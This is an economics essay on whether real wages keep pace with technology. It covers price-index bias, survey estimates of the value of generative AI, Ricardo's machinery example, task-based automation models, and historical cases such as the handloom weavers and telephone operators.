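A compact fluorescent bulb gave 68.3 lumens per watt in 1992, against 0.06 for a sesame-oil lamp, according to Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*. The bulb therefore needed 14.6 watt-hours of electricity to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. At about 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that cost 0.12 cents, which an American worker on about $10.50 an hour earned in 0.4 seconds. Including the price of a $15 bulb that lasted 10,000 hours would bring the total to about a second of work, still around 20,000 times less than in 1800. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019)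 has the whole series, which stops in 1992, before LED bulbs became common.

The money price of 1,000 lumen-hours of light fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to 0.12 cents in 1992, a factor of more than 300. A conventional index, made by linking the prices of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, rose three- to fivefold over the same period. Multiplied together, these changes give Nordhaus's estimate that conventional indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. The error was less than 4 percent a year, but it compounded for nearly two centuries.

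Conventional figures showed American real wages rising about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus grouped the things people buy by how much the products had changed, and assumed that price indexes for the most transformed groups had errors roughly like those in price indexes for light. On his cautious assumptions real wages had risen 40-fold, and on his bolder ones 190-fold.

The measurements of light are much firmer than these two totals. Lighting was a small part of household budgets, so even a thousandfold error in its price cannot distort the whole index much. Nordhaus's totals depend on cars, medicines and telephones being somewhat like light bulbs, but there is no unit like the lumen for measuring what a medicine does for people.

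DeLong (2026), in *Pre-Class Assignment for Tuesday*, writes that people today are about sixteen times richer than their medieval ancestors, measured by the capacity to produce necessities. He asks his economics students at Berkeley whether light shows that people are really richer by many orders of magnitude, and they mostly accept Nordhaus's argument. But someone with a thousand times more light is not a thousand times better off, because the first lamp in a dark room matters much more than the hundredth. The larger estimates make more sense as a measure of how much cheaper some things have become than of how much better people live.

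### How far official inflation is too high

In 1996 a commission set up by the US Senate and led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. It thought the overstatement lay between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

| Source of error | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between categories, such as from beef to chicken | 0.15 |
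| Shoppers switch within a category, such as from one kind of apple to another | 0.25 |
| Shoppers move to cheaper stores | 0.10 |
| Products improve and new ones appear | 0.60 |

More than half of the total came from better and new products. This was the least certain part, because the commission went through the index category by category and often had to rely on judgement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its methods afterwards. In 1999 it adopted a formula that allows for shoppers switching between products within most categories, and it has since extended its quality adjustments and updated the basket more often. Later estimates of the error are only somewhat smaller. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, economists at the Federal Reserve, put it at about 0.9 percentage points in 2003, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.4. Brent Moulton, who had worked on the government's price and output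 statistics, estimated 0.85 points in 2018.

An error of that size is small in any one year but compounds over a career. If official figures showed no change in the real wage over 20 years, but inflation was really 0.85 points lower each year, the real wage would have risen about 18 percent. Over 40 years it would have risen about 40 percent. So the claim that American workers have had no real raise in decades depends partly on how accurate the price index is.

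### Services that cost nothing

A free service has no weight in a price index. Suppose someone pays $15 a month for translations and then finds that a free chatbot does them well enough. Their money wage and the prices in the index have not changed, so their measured real wage stays the same. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces for sale, falls by $15 a month until they spend the money on something else. Hulten and Nakamura (2019) argue in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century* that many of the internet's benefits reach consumers without being counted in GDP.

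One way to value a free service is to find out how much people would have to be paid to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person received one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange. The study used the share who refused at each amount to estimate the average payment people would need.

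The average rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. With an estimated 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year:

$124.50 × 12 months × 115.3 million users = $172 billion

Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only about $14 billion in 2025, so on this estimate users get most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the gains from major new technologies in the second half of the twentieth century. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate for 2024 of $97 billion of value against about $7 billion of American revenue. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value for July 2026 at $183 billion. More people were using the tools by then, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

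Half of users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because a small group wanted far more. About 12 percent turned down even $500, and the study counted them as if $500 were their limit. They account for $60 of the average (0.12 × $500). If their limit were in fact $1,000, the average would be $184.50 and the yearly total $255 billion. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives only $16 billion a year. The median is the wrong basis for a total, but the comparison shows how much the estimated total depends on a small group whose true limits are unknown.

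Nobody actually had to give up AI, and people often name different amounts in answer to hypothetical questions than they accept when real money changes hands, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The respondents came from a paid online survey panel, and such people probably use AI more than most. Someone may also refuse $500 because they doubt the offer or dislike the question. The estimate could also be too low, because a year without AI might be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it.

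Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, which also complicates the survey figure. If AI makes them better at their jobs, part of its value may already show up in their pay, and adding the survey figure to their real wage would count that part twice. Some may have asked for a large sum to give AI up because they feared falling behind colleagues who kept it. In that case, some of the value would vanish if everyone gave it up together.

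Some economists want to publish a broader measure, GDP-B, that adds the value of free and new goods to ordinary GDP. Slides by Collis report that counting Facebook alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017. Improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, would have added 0.63 points, slightly more than the Boskin Commission attributed to all new and improved products combined. Either the commission badly underestimated such gains, or surveys of this type overstate them.

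### Reasons to think the hidden gain is smaller

Statisticians already count many of the price falls that automation brings. They also adjust prices for quality, which is partly why the official index for durable goods has risen so much less than prices overall. Adding a further gain for better screens to the official fall in television prices therefore counts the better screens twice.

The adjustments can also make buyers look better off than they feel. A family that only needs a laptop for email still pays $1,000 for the new model, although the index records a 20 percent fall. If the shop has stopped selling the old model, a family with $800 to spend cannot buy it and has to go without, buy second-hand or choose something worse. The adjustment is right for people who want the extra speed but overstates the gain for others. Households may also have to buy some new products just to keep the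 access they had before, as when employers, banks and schools expect everyone to have a smartphone.

Products can get worse too. About 70 percent of Stantcheva's respondents thought that shrinkflation, in which companies keep the price and cut the size or quality, had become more common. Statisticians can adjust for a smaller packet by comparing prices per ounce, but longer phone waits and fewer shop staff are much harder to measure. The index also leaves out interest on mortgages and car loans. Stantcheva cites research that found much higher recent inflation with that interest included.

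Estimates of the value of new products can depend heavily on the method. In the same book as Nordhaus's study of light, the economist Jerry Hausman estimated the value of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a new flavour of breakfast cereal, and concluded that the official price index for cereal might be too high by 20 percent or more because it ignored new brands. Timothy Bresnahan, one of the book's editors, disputed Hausman's findings. Hausman had used price differences between cities to work out how much shoppers wanted each brand, and Bresnahan argued that national advertising could distort the comparison.

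Even a correctly measured gain may not help people pay their bills. Suppose a tenant's rent goes up by $50 a month in the same year that a free chatbot becomes worth $50 a month more to them. By the survey's logic they are no worse off, but they still have to cover the extra rent by spending less on something else. A fall in the price of things the tenant already buys would free up cash, while a free extra or a better version at the same price would not.

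### American real wages in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found no change in the average real hourly wage between September and October 2026, since pay and prices both rose 0.4 percent. Over the year to September, it had fallen 0.5 percent. There is no official yearly figure for October because prices for October 2025 are missing. Brown (2026), in *Harsh new inflation reality*, assumes that October 2025 prices were halfway between those of September and November, which gives yearly inflation of 4.0 percent. Hourly pay rose 3.1 percent over the year, so the real wage fell about 0.9 percent (1.031 ÷ 1.04 = 0.991).

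Correcting inflation for errors of the size economists have estimated could eliminate these falls in the real wage, but would not show a large gain. If inflation was 0.85 points lower than measured, as Moulton's estimate implies, the real wage rose 0.3 percent over the year to September and was unchanged over the year to October. If it was 1.1 points lower, as the Boskin Commission originally estimated, the real wage rose about 0.2 percent over the year to October.

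Moulton's estimate dates from before chatbots, so their value might be additional to it. The Stanford estimate of that value rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.3 percent of American consumer spending, which is more than $20 trillion a year. That would offset over half of the fall to September for the average person. The typical user gained less. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the median payment people wanted for giving up chatbots rose by about $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is 0.14 percent of average pay of about $68,000.

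The index error also cannot explain why real wage growth turned negative during 2026, unless the error grew. The average real wage was 1.2 percent higher in February than a year before, according to earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, but in May it was 0.8 percent lower than a year before. Taking 0.85 points off inflation would raise both figures by about the same amount, so the drop between them would remain. Much of that drop came from petrol prices, which Brown links to the war in Iran and which are easy to measure.

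Real wages could have risen 5 percent over the year to October only if prices had fallen by 1.8 percent, but the official index showed prices rising by 4.0 percent. The index would have to be wrong by nearly six percentage points in a single year, about seven times the error Moulton estimated.

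## Whether pay keeps up with prices

Cheaper goods do not help workers whose money wages fall by more than prices. This can happen to people in one trade, but it is harder to settle whether it can happen to workers on average. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the stock of capital (the machines, buildings and equipment that people work with) can grow.

### Ricardo's change of mind

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo explained two opposite views of machinery, both of which he had held. He had long believed that machines helped everybody. Competition would lower the price of a machine-made product to its cost, so workers could buy more "with the same money wages". He reasoned that wages would not fall, because the owners of the money that had paid the discharged workers would use it to hire people for something else. If the same workers could make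 four times as many stockings and customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would have to change trades, but the total amount of work would stay the same.

In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition in 1821, Ricardo withdrew the part about workers and wrote that replacing them with machines is "often very injurious" to them. His example is a business owner who produces food and other necessities with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. One year the owner has half the workers build a machine.

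| | Before | The year they build the machine | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages the owner pays | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods the workers produce | £15,000 | £7,500, plus a machine worth £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Goods the owner consumes as profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Goods left to pay the next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The owner has £20,000 of capital and £2,000 of profit throughout. But the fund for wages falls 58 percent, from £13,000 to £5,500, and the owner is under no pressure to restore it. Cheaper goods could make up for that only if prices also fell 58 percent, and Ricardo supposed that the business would produce fewer goods than before.

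Ricardo still thought it unwise to discourage machinery. The owner's £2,000 buys more once goods get cheaper, so the owner can save more and hire more people. Inventions also arrive gradually, and firms mostly pay for them out of new savings. In the example, an owner who had bought the machine with new savings would still have had £13,000 for wages. Ricardo also warned that if a country resisted machines, its capital would go abroad and employ none of its workers. If a machine is so productive that the quantity of goods does not fall, he expected every class to gain, workers partly through lower prices.

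### A proof that workers gain

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, worked out the conditions under which new technology must raise real wages. They make four main assumptions:

- Doubling every input doubles output.
- Firms compete, so prices equal costs, and each input earns what the last unit of it adds to output.
- The interest rate stays the same, so firms can get as much capital as they want on the old terms.
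- Richer and poorer people divide their spending in the same way, so one price index fits everyone.

They also compare economies that have fully adjusted to a technology, and leave out the years of adjustment. Three results follow:

- **Average pay.** The average real wage rises if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- **At least one winner.** Even without that condition, the real wage of at least one type of worker rises.
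- **Free choice of occupation.** If people can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains, because the pay gaps between occupations stay the same and all wages have to rise together.

The proof is short for an economy with one type of worker and one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. With the price of the good set at 1, the wage is also the real wage, and workers get what remains after firms have paid for everything else:

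wage bill = output − materials − cost of capital

The cost of capital is the capital stock multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate, which is how fast machines wear out. A better technology produces more from the same inputs. Firms may respond by buying more machines, but the last machine they buy adds exactly as much to output as it costs, so a small increase in the number of machines raises output and the cost of capital equally. The same is true of materials. Workers therefore receive all the extra output that the technology produces from the same inputs.

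To prove that some type of worker must gain, suppose first that there is only one type, whose pay stays at $20 an hour, and consider the good whose price has risen the most. Its cost consists of wages, which have not changed, and of materials and machines, whose prices have risen by no more than its own. If wages are half the cost and everything else has become 10 percent more expensive, the good costs only 5 percent more to make, so its price cannot have risen by 10 percent. The same reasoning rules out a rise of any size. Since no price has risen and better technology has lowered some costs, $20 buys more than before. With several types of worker, the argument applies to the type with the largest pay rise.

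Average pay needs the extra condition because a technology can make machines more useful without making them easier to build. Demand for machines then drives up their price. The people who build them earn more, but so do the people who own them, and average pay can fall. Caselli and Manning note that most data show investment goods getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. By contrast, semiconductor prices rose 26 percent in the year to April 2026, but Caselli and Manning's theorem applies to economies that have settled down, not to those in an investment boom.

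When the average real wage rises, a government could tax the workers who gain and compensate those who lose. Caselli and Manning point out that this would not require a tax on robots, although they expect the politics to be difficult.

### When the gain goes to somebody else

The assumption about interest rates matters most. Suppose an economy's annual output, net of materials, is 100. Interest and depreciation on its capital stock of 300 come to 40 a year, which leaves 60 for workers. A new technology then adds 2 to output. If the cost of capital stays at 40, the wage bill rises to 62. But if the interest rate rises by one percentage point, the owners of the capital receive another 3, and the wage bill falls to 59 even though the economy produces more.

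A rise of two thirds of a point would have been enough to cancel their gain. (Firms would use a little less capital once it became more expensive, so the loss would be slightly smaller than this arithmetic suggests.)

Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for interest rates to stay higher permanently. In most standard models, the long-run rate depends on economic growth and on how impatient people are to spend, and new machines do not change their patience. Rates are quite likely to rise during the adjustment, however. In Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an advance in AI raises the return on every kind of capital, most of all AI itself, but the effect fades with time. Longer lives lower returns in the same model because people save more for retirement. Wages still rise after the AI advance because AI on balance makes workers more productive, unless firms can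 replace labour with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

The gain can also go to the owners of some scarce input. Suppose workers receive 55 of the original 100, capital 40, and the owners of a mineral 5. The new technology adds 2 to output but needs a lot of the mineral, so the mineral owners' income rises to 9. If capital still receives 40, workers are left with 102 − 40 − 9 = 53. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that require a rare earth, and land in crowded cities could have the same effect.

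Competition is the other condition that can fail. Somebody still gains from better technology if firms keep charging the same percentage above cost, but wages can fall if the technology lets firms raise that percentage. In the first example, if firms could keep an extra 3 percent of sales as profit, they would take about 3.1 out of the 62, leaving workers with 58.9. The lone supplier of packing machines, who charged just under the cost of labour, was an extreme case.

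### Slightly cheaper machines and much cheaper ones

Caselli and Manning's proof does not distinguish between technology that takes over workers' tasks and technology that helps them work faster. Economists who study automation usually make this distinction by treating production as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can perform. The real wage is then the labour share times output per worker, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* explains that wages come under pressure when the displacement effect on the labour share outweighs the productivity effect on output.

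The same economy can illustrate how large each effect might be. Its output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task keeps its share of spending. Machines then take over tasks that make up 6 percent of costs, so the labour share drops from 60 to 54 percent.

Suppose also that total spending in dollars stays the same. Average pay then falls by 10 percent (54 ÷ 60 = 0.9), no matter how productive the machines are. Workers can buy more only if prices fall by more than 10 percent.

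| Stock of capital | Cost of the machine compared with labour | Output | Fall in money pay | Fall in prices | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 percent cheaper | 100.6 | 10 percent | 0.6 percent | down 9.5 percent |
| Fixed | a tenth of the cost | 114.0 | 10 percent | 12.3 percent | up 2.6 percent |
| Can grow | 20 percent cheaper | 113.9 | 10 percent | 12.2 percent | up 2.5 percent |
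| Can grow | a tenth of the cost | 143.5 | 10 percent | 30.3 percent | up 29 percent |

(The two middle rows are nearly identical by coincidence.)

If the capital stock can grow at an unchanged cost, a machine that does 6 percent of the work at a tenth of the cost of labour would make production cheaper by a factor of 10^0.06 = 1.15 before wages change. Firms then compete for workers and bid up the real wage until costs again equal prices. Since wages are now 54 percent of costs, the real wage has to rise by a factor of 10^(0.06 ÷ 0.54) = 1.29. If the machine were only 20 percent cheaper than labour, labour would cost 1.25 times as much as the machine, and the real wage would rise by a factor of only 1.25^(0.06 ÷ 0.54) = 1.025.

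With a fixed capital stock, a machine that beats labour by a factor *c* gives

real wage = 0.893 × c^0.06

times its old level. Most of the 0.893 is the fall in the labour share, a factor of 0.9. The rest is a small loss from spreading the same capital over more tasks. The real wage gets back to its old level when *c* is about 6.5, so the machine has to do the work for less than a sixth of what people cost.

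A fixed capital stock hurts workers for much the same reason as in Ricardo's example. Machines for the new tasks are taken from other jobs, which leaves the people in those jobs with less equipment. In the top row, the income from each unit of capital rises by about 16 percent, and Caselli and Manning's theorem does not apply when the return rises like this. When capital can grow, its return does not rise, but firms need 31 percent more capital even for the machine that is only 20 percent cheaper.

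The estimate of a 9.5 percent fall is slightly too high. Once pay has fallen and capital has become more expensive, the machine that was 20 percent cheaper than labour costs about 2 percent more than labour. Firms would therefore stop a little short of automating all 6 percent, and the real wage would fall by about 8.5 percent.

### How wide the margin has to be

Jones argues in his AI Frontiers essay that if AI is going to outdo people at a task, workers should "hope it beats us by a mile". Machines that are barely better than people save buyers very little, he writes, and cost firms so much that workers' share of income shrinks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) similarly argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that "brilliant" technologies are not the ones to fear. They see the danger in what they call so-so technologies, which replace people but barely raise productivity.

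The table shows that once a machine is going to do a task, a better machine always means higher average pay. Making the machine ten times cheaper than labour, instead of 20 percent cheaper, displaces no more workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* calls such improvements the deepening of automation and lists them, along with growth of the capital stock, among the forces that raise demand for labour.

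But Jones's warning about machines that are only slightly cheaper than people depends on capital being scarce. If the capital stock can grow freely, even a machine 20 percent cheaper than people raises the average real wage slightly. If it cannot, machines may have to be much more than 6.5 times cheaper than people to avoid lowering the real wage. The 6.5 figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, which makes it harder to substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 75 times, and a machine that costs a tenth as much as labour lowers the real wage by 5 percent.

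Jones also expects workers' share of income to rise as machines improve, because spending on very cheap machines becomes tiny. With an elasticity of 1, the labour share instead stays at 54 percent however cheap the machines get. With an elasticity of 0.5 and capital that can grow, it recovers to 58 percent when machines cost a tenth as much as labour, and all the way to 60 percent if they are free. But when machines cost a tenth as much as labour, the real wage rises only 16 percent, compared with 29 percent when the elasticity is 1.

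*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy where machines keep improving as firms collect more data. In this model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stop growing. When tasks are good substitutes, automation stops before it reaches every task, and wages keep rising.

Farming is Jones's main historical evidence. In the eighteenth century 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and workers still receive about two thirds of national income. This fits the bottom row of the table. A combine harvester in 2001 could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours, which made it far more than 6.5 times as productive as a person, and the country had two centuries to build up its capital. Jones also mentions England's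 Captain Swing riots of 1830, when farm workers with few other jobs to go to destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work.

### How long capital takes to catch up

Whether it is better to assume a fixed or a growing capital stock depends on how many countries automate and how long they have. Bastani and colleagues could let capital grow freely because they modelled a small economy that rents it at a world rate, which is reasonable for one country acting alone. If every country automates at once, the extra capital has to come from the world's savings, and accumulating it takes years.

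Berg, Buffie and Zanna modelled those years in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, a 2018 IMF working paper. Their model differs from the table in two ways. It treats robots as a separate kind of capital that can replace people, while buildings and ordinary equipment make both people and robots more productive. It also assumes that workers spend everything they earn, so only the owners of capital save.

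In one of the milder scenarios, robots gradually become three times as productive. Owners put their money into robots at first, because robots pay best, and the stock of ordinary capital shrinks by 4 percent in five years. It takes 14 years to get back above its starting level. The real wage stays below its starting level until about year 20. By then the economy has enough buildings and equipment to make human labour valuable again, and in the long run the real wage rises 24 percent. Output rises 71 percent, and labour's share of income drops from 61 to 44 percent. Multiplying the change in labour's share by the change in output gives the wage figure, apart from rounding:

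0.44 ÷ 0.61 × 1.71 = 1.23

If the stock of ordinary capital could never grow, the real wage would end up 11 percent lower and output only 21 percent higher. So nearly all the long-run benefit to workers comes from the investment in ordinary capital that follows the robots.

Berg and colleagues add up the gains and losses over the whole period, giving later years less weight. By this measure, workers lose the equivalent of about 1 percent of their original consumption, and capital owners gain nearly 24 percent. Wages stay low for 12 years in the most favourable cases, and for between 20 and more than 50 years in others. A worker who was 45 when the robots arrived would probably retire before pay recovered.

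It also gets longer and deeper the more easily robots can replace people, although the eventual gain gets larger too. Pay falls at the start whenever

elasticity between robots and people > elasticity between ordinary capital and work ÷ ordinary capital's share of costs

The paper's values give a threshold of 0.5 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.4. Berg and colleagues use 2.5 as a moderately low value for robots, though they say they know of no direct estimate. If robots and workers are perfect substitutes, wages fall and never recover.

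This is consistent with Caselli and Manning, who compared only the beginning and the end of the transition. In the IMF model, too, the return on capital goes back to normal in the long run and the real wage ends up higher, unless robots are perfect substitutes for people. But the model assumes that workers save nothing. If they owned some of the robots, they would receive part of the higher return on capital during the bad decades.

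Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, looked at the speed of AI investment. They divide the economy into "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, such as surgery or classroom teaching, which people must do in person. In their model, AI can take over intelligence tasks, and workers can move freely to physical ones.

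In the main simulation, the amount of AI capital stays fixed while AI takes over more tasks. Wages rise at first because output grows, then fall because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and compete with one another. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising until some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence work, then level off. If it doubles every two years and there are products that can easily replace physical goods and services, wages again rise and then fall.

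Recent growth looks closer to the fast case, where doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, or more than twentyfold. Output is not the same as capital, but Kording and Marinescu count better algorithms as part of AI capital, so the comparison is roughly fair. It is uncertain whether growth can continue at that rate until AI has taken over most intelligence work.

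Wages rise and then level off in the fast case because Kording and Marinescu assume that physical and intelligence work are complements. A better lesson plan, for example, still needs a teacher in the room. They took the degree of complementarity from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing, which is a rough guide to how lesson plans and teachers combine. They also assume that machines are much worse at replacing people in physical work, so rapid progress in robotics would change the results.

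One of their findings would be easy to check. In their model, automation cannot lower wages unless the share of people employed in intelligence work falls. If that share does not fall, something other than AI is probably holding back pay. They suggest investing in physical capital while AI spreads, because workers who move into physical jobs will be worth more to employers if they have good equipment.

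### A falling labour share with rising wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a smaller labour share has usually been good for American pay. They too write the real wage as the labour share times output per worker, and they prove that, for a given range of technologies, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. A country with more capital may gain more from using it for more tasks.

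Autor and Kausik estimate that in all 12 rich countries they study, the labour share is higher than the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the American share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Autor and Kausik attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other 11 countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

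The estimates are much less solid than the idea behind them. They compare the actual economy with an imaginary one that has a lower labour share but the same capital and the same measured efficiency. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik find for the United States, their formula becomes

output per hour = efficiency × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour share)

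Suppose there is $200 of capital for each hour of work. Cutting the labour share from 0.60 to 0.59 then raises output by 5.4 percent, since 200^0.01 = 1.054, and the wage by 3.7 percent. Counting capital in thousands of dollars is equally valid and makes it 0.2 per hour. The same cut then lowers output by 1.6 percent, since 0.2^0.01 = 0.984, and the wage by 3.2 percent. The results differ only because of the choice of unit, so the figure of 16 percent is not very reliable.

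The more modest claim, that pay can rise while the labour share falls, does not depend on those estimates. It holds in three of the four rows of the worked example and in the long run of the IMF model. Autor and Kausik make this claim assuming competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a labour share that falls because of new technology or more capital. If the share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too, because there is no extra output to make up for the loss.

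### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with links to the labour movement, believes that the balance of power between employers and workers explains most of what has happened to pay. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, point out that since 1979 only the best-paid tenth of American workers have seen their wages grow at close to the rate of productivity. They blame weaker unions, a federal minimum wage that lost value, and long periods of high unemployment. They argue that technology mostly helped workers, and that without it the typical worker's wages would have grown even more slowly since 1979, or perhaps fallen.

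Bivens and Zipperer disagree with many other economists about how employers set pay. In a competitive labour market, an employer who pays less than workers are worth loses them to a rival, so wages change only when the demand for labour or its supply changes. Bivens and Zipperer say that researchers who assume this will see a fall in the relative pay of workers without degrees and infer, often with little direct evidence, that technology made those workers less useful. If employers can pay less than workers are worth, weaker unions could cause the same fall.

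In the economy with a wage bill of 62, the wage bill would fall to 58.9 if employers became able to hold pay 5 percent below its competitive level. That would hurt workers as much as the one-point rise in the interest rate. As with mark-ups, the harm to real wages comes from an increase in employers' power, because pay would still grow along with output if the gap between pay and its competitive level stayed constant.

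Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence is the late 1990s, when most workers got healthy raises even as the internet spread and productivity growth picked up sharply. They credit low unemployment, which forced employers to compete for staff. This is a single episode, and the internet of the 1990s may have taken over fewer tasks than AI will, but it shows that rapid technological change need not hold down pay.

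Their stronger claim is that technology mostly sets the pace of growth, while policies and institutions determine who gets it. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated this in a May webinar, where it described its alarm about AI as "pretty low". The task model conflicts with that claim. In the worked example, the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent although every market is competitive and nobody's bargaining power has changed. Either machines or market power could have caused the fall in the American labour share, so the share alone cannot settle the argument, and prices would be more informative. If machines are responsible, goods should be getting cheaper to make and to buy, and if market power is responsible, the gap between prices and costs should be widening.

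Bargaining power probably matters less when prices are falling, because workers can then buy more without a raise, as Selgin argues of the 1920s.

American prices were rising in late 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else*, published in November, reports that wage growth had slowed steadily over the previous year and that spending on AI was the economy's only real source of strength. Weak bargaining power would explain the slowdown, but so would the early years of the IMF model, when money goes into robots before the equipment that makes workers more valuable.

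## Workers who compete with the machine

Average pay can keep up with prices while pay in one trade falls sharply. Someone who makes the same thing as a machine has to sell it at the price of the machine-made version. Whether that person ends up poorer depends on how far the prices of other things fall.

### A shoemaker and two prices

A shoemaker makes one pair of shoes an hour by hand and sells it for $20. Suppose leather is free, so the whole $20 is pay. Everything else the shoemaker buys costs $20 a unit, so an hour's work buys one unit. Machines then lower the price of shoes to $1 a pair. Customers will not pay extra for a handmade pair, so the shoemaker now earns $1 an hour.

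| New price of other goods | What an hour's work buys | Change in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.05 units | down 95 percent |
| $2 | 0.5 units | down 50 percent |
| $1 | 1 unit | none |
| $0.50 | 2 units | up 100 percent |

The money wage has fallen 95 percent in every row. The real wage depends on how that fall compares with the fall in the price of what the shoemaker buys:

real wage, compared with before = (new ÷ old price of what you sell) ÷ (new ÷ old price of what you buy)

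In the last row this is 0.05 ÷ 0.025 = 2. The shoemaker gains if the prices of other goods fall by more than 95 percent and loses if they fall by less.

The top row describes an economy that has automated only shoemaking. Nobody would stay in the trade for long at $1 an hour if other trades still paid $20. But a shoemaker who starts again in another trade may earn only a beginner's $12, which would leave them 40 percent worse off instead of 95 percent. The loss depends on how quickly people can leave and what their next job pays.

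### The English handloom weavers

In the early nineteenth century about one in ten British men wove cotton by hand, mostly at home. Machines first raised their pay and later made them poor. In the 1780s spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93 percent more than they would have at their old pay of about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. They therefore earned about a third more than the labourer (0.7 × 1.93 = 1.35).

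Then power looms took over the weaving as well.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0 percent |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10 percent |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55 percent |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95 percent |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100 percent |

Handloom weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, before their numbers fell much. There were almost as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820, even though machines wove more than half the cloth by then. Most of them spent those years doing the same work at a price set by competition from machines, and their earnings ended up at what Allen calls bare-bones subsistence. Building labourers earned about 40 percent more than weavers around 1770, and three to four times as much by the middle of the nineteenth century.

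The weavers' pay was less secure than the shoemaker's because they did not sell the cloth themselves. Manufacturers supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. In the good years a standard 29-yard piece sold for about 300 pence, of which yarn cost 189. Allen calculates that the same piece would have sold for 245 pence if weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage. So an 18 percent lower price for cloth went with roughly half the pay for weaving it. The shoemaker has the same problem if leather is not free. When a pair sells for $1 and the leather costs 60 cents, an hour's work earns 40 cents.

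Hand weavers' high pay also made the power loom profitable sooner. William Horrocks's loom, the first to succeed commercially, made about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could still undercut hand weaving because hand weavers' wages had risen so much. Allen estimates that if their pay had stayed at its old level, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820. In Ulster, where linen weavers worked for about a shilling a day, hand looms survived through the 1840s. Power looms spread there only after the Famine had reduced the number of workers and pushed up wages. Low pay can delay a machine's adoption for a time, but it leaves workers with the low incomes they hoped to avoid.

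### The American telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in 1920. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half the country, usually converting smaller cities all at once.

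In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that converted at different times to measure the effect on workers. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Young women who entered the labour market later were still as likely to have a job as before, as offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages settled at a much lower level, although wage data from the period are limited.

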